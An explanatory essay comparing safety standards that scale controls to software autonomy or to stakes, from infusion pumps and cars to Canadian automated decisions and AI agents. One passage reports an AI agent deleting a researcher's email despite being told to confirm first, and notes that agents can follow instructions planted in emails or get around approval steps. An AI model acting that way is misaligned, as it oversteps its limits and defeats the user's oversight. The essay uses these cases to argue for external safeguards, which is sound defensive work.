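There are five categories of software. Autonomous software controls the equipment, and no planned, safe intervention is possible in time. Semi-autonomous software also controls the equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. "Redundant fault tolerant" software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, and has independent backups for each hazard. Influential software only provides information for an operator's decisions. Software in the last category has no effect on safety.

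The categories are easy to illustrate with a hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, although makers of real pumps follow medical standards instead of this table. Suppose a new software function calculates how fast the pump should deliver a strong painkiller. The numbers in the table show how rigorously engineers must check the function, with 1 the strictest.

| Control category | Version of the pump function | Error could kill | Error could permanently disable someone in part | Error could cost someone a day's work | Error could cause a smaller injury |
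|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Changes the rate; nothing else can step in soon enough | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | Changes the rate; a separate monitor has time to stop the pump | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Changes the rate once a nurse approves; independent backups cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | Suggests a rate; the nurse decides and sets the pump by hand | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
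| No safety impact | Only counts the pump's hours of use for billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Too much of a strong painkiller can stop a patient's breathing, so the column for fatal errors applies. In that column, the adviser gets a 3, the version that needs approval gets a 2, and both automatic versions get a 1. At 5, no safety work is necessary. At 4, engineers must run tests aimed specifically at safety. At 3, those tests must be in-depth, and engineers must also analyse the software's requirements and architecture. At 2, they must also analyse the detailed design, and at 1, the code as well.

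If the automatic pump's checks are incomplete, the team has to record the risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing checks or prepare a formal case for accepting the high risk.

Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, describe these categories as a unique feature of the standard and agree that software with more control needs more work to assure its reliability. But the categories depend on more than autonomy. If a nurse's approval is the only safeguard, the pump doesn't belong in the third row, because that category also requires redundant, independent protection against each hazard.

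Advice can also rank higher than expected. The suggested rate counts as merely influential if the nurse works from the doctor's prescription and would manage without it. If nurses rely on it to choose the dose, it fits better in the third category, which also covers safety-critical information used for critical decisions. An alarm that tells a nurse to act immediately because a patient has stopped breathing controls nothing, but it is semi-autonomous because the patient may die if it fails to sound. The categories therefore measure how much depends on the software, which is often a better guide to the danger than who takes the final action.

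### Whether a person could prevent the accident

Carmakers use a different standard, ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazard from an electrical or electronic fault by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how well the driver or someone else involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time. This last factor is called controllability. A fault is "simply controllable" if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, "normally controllable" if at least 90% could, and "difficult to control" if fewer could.

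These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. A steering fault that could kill people during everyday driving gets a B if it is simply controllable, a C if normally controllable and a D if difficult to control. When no one has to watch the road, most serious steering faults become difficult to control, so the engineering requirements become stricter even without a rule about autonomy itself.

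ISO 26262 provides the most precise form of the argument for stricter controls, because the credit it gives for human intervention depends on what share of people would succeed. Engineers have to estimate that share, and an estimate based on attentive drivers will be too high, because drivers look away more when the car is doing part of the driving. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. A separate standard applies if software works exactly as designed but misclassifies a lorry as sky.

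ISO 26262 has attracted interest outside the car industry because it is detailed. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes how to use it for military systems, on the grounds that the military standard gives little detail about the specific measures for each level of risk.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency combines autonomy and risk in another way. It sorts AI systems into three levels. At level 1, the AI assists a person by improving their information or helping them choose what to do. At level 2, a person and an AI work as a team, and the AI can make and carry out some decisions while the person oversees it. Level 3 is advanced automation, which the agency divides into systems whose actions a person can override and systems whose actions cannot be overridden. Its 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2. The requirements for developers depend on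 both the level and how badly a failure could affect safety, so a low-risk level 2 tool may face fewer requirements than a safety-critical level 1 tool.

The FAA's 2003 advice that automation should only make suggestions in riskier tasks caps autonomy rather than requiring more testing. Applied literally, it would rule out the fighter jet's automatic pull-up. The same document has a more flexible rule that users should be able to override automation unless there is too little time for them to decide. It also requires designers to test automated systems under both normal and failure conditions, which would reveal more about a dangerous system than its place on a scale of automation levels.

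### Advice that a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a lot of medical software as medical devices, but Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional instead of replacing or directing their judgment. Finally, it must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

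For the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and show what is unknown about the particular patient. A doctor who sees that the software lacked a blood test result it normally uses has a reason to doubt its recommendation.

The FDA oversees some software that only gives advice, but not all of it. It doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device and keeps it under oversight. A doctor is unlikely to have time to check an urgent recommendation, and the FDA notes that automation bias increases under time pressure.

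The FDA's other distinctions depend in most cases on whether the person receiving a recommendation can check it, and autonomy doesn't explain them either. Software that measures a growth on a scan is a device even if a radiologist makes every decision. Software that advises patients or their carers is also a device, presumably because they are less able to judge the advice.

But clinicians who can check a recommendation may not do so. The AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests. Including deliberately wrong recommendations in those tests would show whether clinicians use the information the software gives them.

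The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. The 2026 guidance moved the limit on urgent uses from the condition about supporting judgment to the condition about independent review. The limit makes more sense there, but according to Covington the FDA's overall approach hasn't changed.

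### Starting from the impact

Canada's federal government starts with a decision's possible effects on people. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to decisions that affect people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they get a benefit or a permit. A department must first complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The score depends partly on how long the effects would last and whether they could be reversed, and it places the system at one of four impact levels. The table follows the directive's 2023 text.

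| Impact level | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The system | No special approval |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human | The Treasury Board |

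The US military standard bases its testing requirements on how much control the software has. The Canadian directive instead limits how much a department can automate a decision according to the decision's impact. A department can automate a minor permit without an approver, but at level III a human must make the decision, no matter how much testing the department does.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive covers partial automation, so a department can't avoid it by having an officer make the final decision. Its examples include software that recommends approving or denying a benefit, summarises a file for an officer or estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. From impact level II upwards, at least one qualified expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary.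 The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments in June 2025 strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials.

The weak point is the human decision at levels III and IV. The directive requires training for the staff involved, but not evidence that they catch mistakes. An inattentive officer could therefore be making the decisions where an error would do the most lasting harm.

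The directive also exempts software that only automates a calculation or follows straightforward rules set by law. This is sensible for a rule that applicants must be 18. Under the guide, Robodebt's formula should not qualify, because it replaced a judgment about when someone had earned their money, even though it might have looked like a calculation. Officials therefore have to check what a formula assumes before they exempt it.

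### Controls that can replace approval

An organisation that removes an approval step can choose from several other controls. Each is useful against a different kind of failure, so doubling one doesn't make up for the lack of another.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Example for card blocking | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The system handles cases it can't judge | It blocks personal cards but refers business accounts to staff | Mistakes on personal cards |
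| Restricted permissions | The system does something nobody intended | Its login can block cards but can't move money | Misuse of the permissions it needs |
| Reversible actions | A mistake causes lasting harm | The customer can lift a block by phone | Harm before the reversal |
| Limits on speed and volume | One fault affects thousands of people | It stops after 100 blocks in an hour and alerts staff | Slow, steady errors |
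| Automated checks | Individual actions are wrong | A separate program looks for a travel notice | Mistakes that both programs make |
| Logs | Nobody can tell what happened or who needs help | The bank records the data and score behind each block | The original harm |
| Stop function | A known fault continues | The night manager can switch off blocking | Faults that nobody notices |
| Staged release | A fault appears only in real use | The software starts with 1% of customers | Rare faults and later changes |
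| Notice and appeal | Only the customer knows the facts | A text explains the block and how to challenge it | Customers who can't or don't respond |

The military standard ranks safety measures by how effective they generally are. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by changing the design to make it less likely or less severe, then engineered safety features, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The standard advises against relying only on this last group when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. Approval steps aren't on the list, but they belong near the bottom because they are procedures that depend on a person's attention. By this ranking, software that can't move money is safer than software that needs an analyst's approval to move it.

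Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, apply similar reasoning to AI agents. They separate an agent's autonomy from its agency, which is what it can see and change. At the lowest level of agency, an agent works only with text that the user supplies. At the second level it can use safe tools on its own computer, and at the third it can read outside sources. At the fourth it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as adding a pending note to a case file. At the highest level it can make final submissions and payments.

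They argue that an agent with more autonomy should usually have less agency, because people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes. An agent that reads new legislation all day and posts summaries to an internal page can run unattended, since it can't alter official records. An agent that can update records or send formal notices is also workable if an official triggers every step. An agent that completes a whole procurement process by itself is the hardest to justify. This is a design framework with worked examples and no experiments, so it can't establish how much agency is too much.

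Safin and Balta also distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always stops for a person, from an escalation, where the agent decides that it needs help. Escalations save time on easy cases but depend on the agent noticing that a case is hard. A checkpoint before each final payment would still work if the agent were confidently wrong, provided the person was paying attention.

Limits on volume are useful because they don't require anyone to understand the fault in advance. Suppose the bank's software normally blocks 40 cards an hour, and a bad update makes it try to block 5,000. With a limit of 100, the other 4,900 customers can still use their cards while staff investigate. But a genuine attack on thousands of cards would also reach the limit, so someone has to be available to raise it quickly.

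A staged release needs enough cases to reveal the failures that matter. If the bank sees no serious mistakes in its first 1,000 automatic blocks, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At 500,000 blocks a year, that would be 1,500 serious mistakes. A trial of that size would probably expose a common fault, but it can't rule out rare ones.

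Unlike the other controls, notice and appeal also bring in information the bank may not have. They work badly when the harm is immediate or when the people most affected are least able to complain. Michigan's agency reversed most of the fraud findings that claimants had never appealed, so a low appeal rate is poor evidence that an automatic system is accurate.

### Why a limit must be outside the model

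A safety researcher told an open-source AI agent to confirm with her before acting, but it deleted her email anyway. Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language doesn't necessarily restrict what an agent can do, and that a person may step in too late once an agent is acting on its own.

An instruction to ask for confirmation before deleting emails is one part of the text an agent's language model uses to choose its next action. The model will usually comply, but the email service doesn't enforce the instruction and will carry out any deletion the agent's login allows. Software that manages a long task may drop the instruction when it shortens the earlier conversation. The model may also treat "clean up my inbox" as the confirmation it needed, or follow a conflicting instruction in one of the emails.

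An agent that asks before 99.9% of deletions can still be unsafe. Its failures tend to come together, because an agent that has lost the instruction to ask has lost it for every later message too. It might ask every time for weeks and then empty the inbox in a few minutes, whereas if its failures were scattered at random, it would delete only about two messages in 2,000 without asking.

A login that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them would have given the researcher a real limit. A separate program could have held each deletion until she clicked a button that the agent couldn't press, or the email service could have kept deleted messages for 30 days regardless of the agent's requests. The stop function also has to be separate from the model. A message saying "stop" is just another instruction that the model may fail to follow, but cutting off the agent's access to the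 account works even if it does.

Yan built a program of this kind, which sits between an agent and its tools. It uses a language model to label each tool by what it can do, such as spending money or deleting something. Ordinary code then applies the user's rule before passing on the agent's request. If several rules apply, the program follows the strictest. If a label is missing or uncertain, it asks the user.

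The main weakness is that the labels can be wrong. In a test on 100 unfamiliar tools, the program's action labels exactly matched those of human reviewers for 69, and its main label was right for 90. Yan deliberately included difficult tools, so everyday accuracy may be better. But the program relies on each tool's description, so it could mislabel a tool that is described as a folder organiser but deletes files. A login that can't delete anything avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on recognising a dangerous request.

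Limits enforced outside the agent, such as permissions, can also fail if someone sets them too broadly or the agent finds another route to the same result. They are still easier to trust than an instruction to the agent, because an engineer can test them by having the agent attempt a forbidden action and checking whether it is blocked.

### Certificates for agents

A company that uses another firm's agent usually can't inspect these limits. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would describe how an agent behaves and be issued to its developer by an independent body. Other developers could use them to assess risks and design safeguards. In systems with several agents, one agent could also use another's certificate. For example, a bank's agent might withhold a payment instruction from an agent without a certificate showing that it waits for approval.

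A certificate that gave only a level of autonomy would leave out what Safin and Balta call agency. Two agents that both ask before "consequential" actions could carry very different risks if one can read a calendar and the other can empty a bank account. A useful certificate would list the agent's tools and permissions, which actions need approval, and what enforces the approval requirement. It would also have to expire when the developer changes any of these, since a new tool can make an old test result irrelevant.

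The word "autonomous" can be confusing here. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, which treated "low-level autonomous capabilities" in a model as a sign of significantly higher risk. That phrase refers to the model's abilities, which an autonomy certificate wouldn't measure. A very able model that must always ask for approval might get a certificate for low autonomy, but its developer would still need strong safeguards in case it got around the approval step.

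### Should stakes matter more than autonomy?

Critics of autonomy-based rules can compare a spam filter with a bail recommendation. The filter acts on millions of messages without human approval, and almost nobody wants an official to certify it. The bail recommendation has no effect until a judge acts, but a mistake in it could keep someone in jail. Regulators with limited time should therefore focus on the recommendation.

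The military standard supports this. If the worst result is a minor injury, software gets a 4 whether it only advises or acts alone, while advisory software that could contribute to a death gets a 3. Safin and Balta add that whether an action can be undone does not depend on who authorised it. For example, an owner's approval does not make a deleted archive recoverable.

The stakes determine how much protection people need, and the system's autonomy affects how much of it a human reviewer already provides. Suppose two hospitals use the same software to set the rate of the same drug, but only one has an attentive nurse who checks each change. The possible harm to a patient is the same in both, but the hospital without the nurse needs another way to catch mistakes. Autonomy can also raise the total stakes by letting a system act on far more people before anyone notices a fault. It therefore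 makes sense to consider first how severe and reversible the effects could be, as Canada does, and then what would stop a mistake in each case.

### When an automated check beats a person

The same reasoning sometimes favours the more autonomous system. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. A developer who replaces manual approval with that check gives the agent more autonomy and probably makes it safer. A rule that always required extra controls for the automatic version would then burden the option that is probably safer.

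One could reply that the automated check is the stronger control that higher autonomy is said to require. This is right, but it also means that the system with the human approver needed a stronger control too. A regulator who accepts the experiment's results should worry at least as much about agents whose only protection is a person clicking "allow".

A better reason to keep some human involvement is that a check missing 11% of dangerous commands may miss the same kind every time, and an attacker can keep trying until they find a command that gets through. People also notice problems that nobody designed a check for, such as a rule that produces thousands of false debts. A bank could let the automated check handle routine actions, have analysts review a sample of its decisions, and require human approval for the few actions that could cause severe and lasting harm.

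### The reward for adding a button

Strict rules for automatic systems can also encourage companies to add approvers who do very little. Suppose testing an automatic hiring system to the required standard would cost an employer $400,000, while testing a system with a human approver would cost only $50,000. The employer could pay someone $60,000 a year to click "approve" and still save money for more than five years. Applicants would get neither the extra testing nor a real review. This example illustrates Green's worry about human oversight.

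Regulators could remove most of the incentive by applying the same basic controls to automatic decisions and to recommendations that a human must approve, as Canada's directive and the EU's AI Act largely do. A recommendation that could deprive someone of their livelihood would then need testing, logs, notice and a way to appeal, whether or not a person approves it.

If a regulator relaxes some requirements because a person approves each action, how far it relaxes them should depend on evidence that reviewers catch errors. The regulator could relax them substantially for an employer whose reviewers refuse 85% of planted errors, and hardly at all for one whose reviewers refuse 10%. ISO 26262 already uses this logic in considering what share of drivers could avoid an accident. Without any such evidence, the regulator would treat the system as automatic.

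Testing whether reviewers catch mistakes takes effort, and the results can be misleading. A small charity that uses software to sort grant applications may receive too few of them to test its reviewers properly, and reviewers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. Regulators could exempt decisions with minor, reversible effects and let small organisations use results from others with the same software and similar working conditions. For serious decisions, an organisation should not get lighter controls for having human reviewers unless it can show that they catch mistakes.
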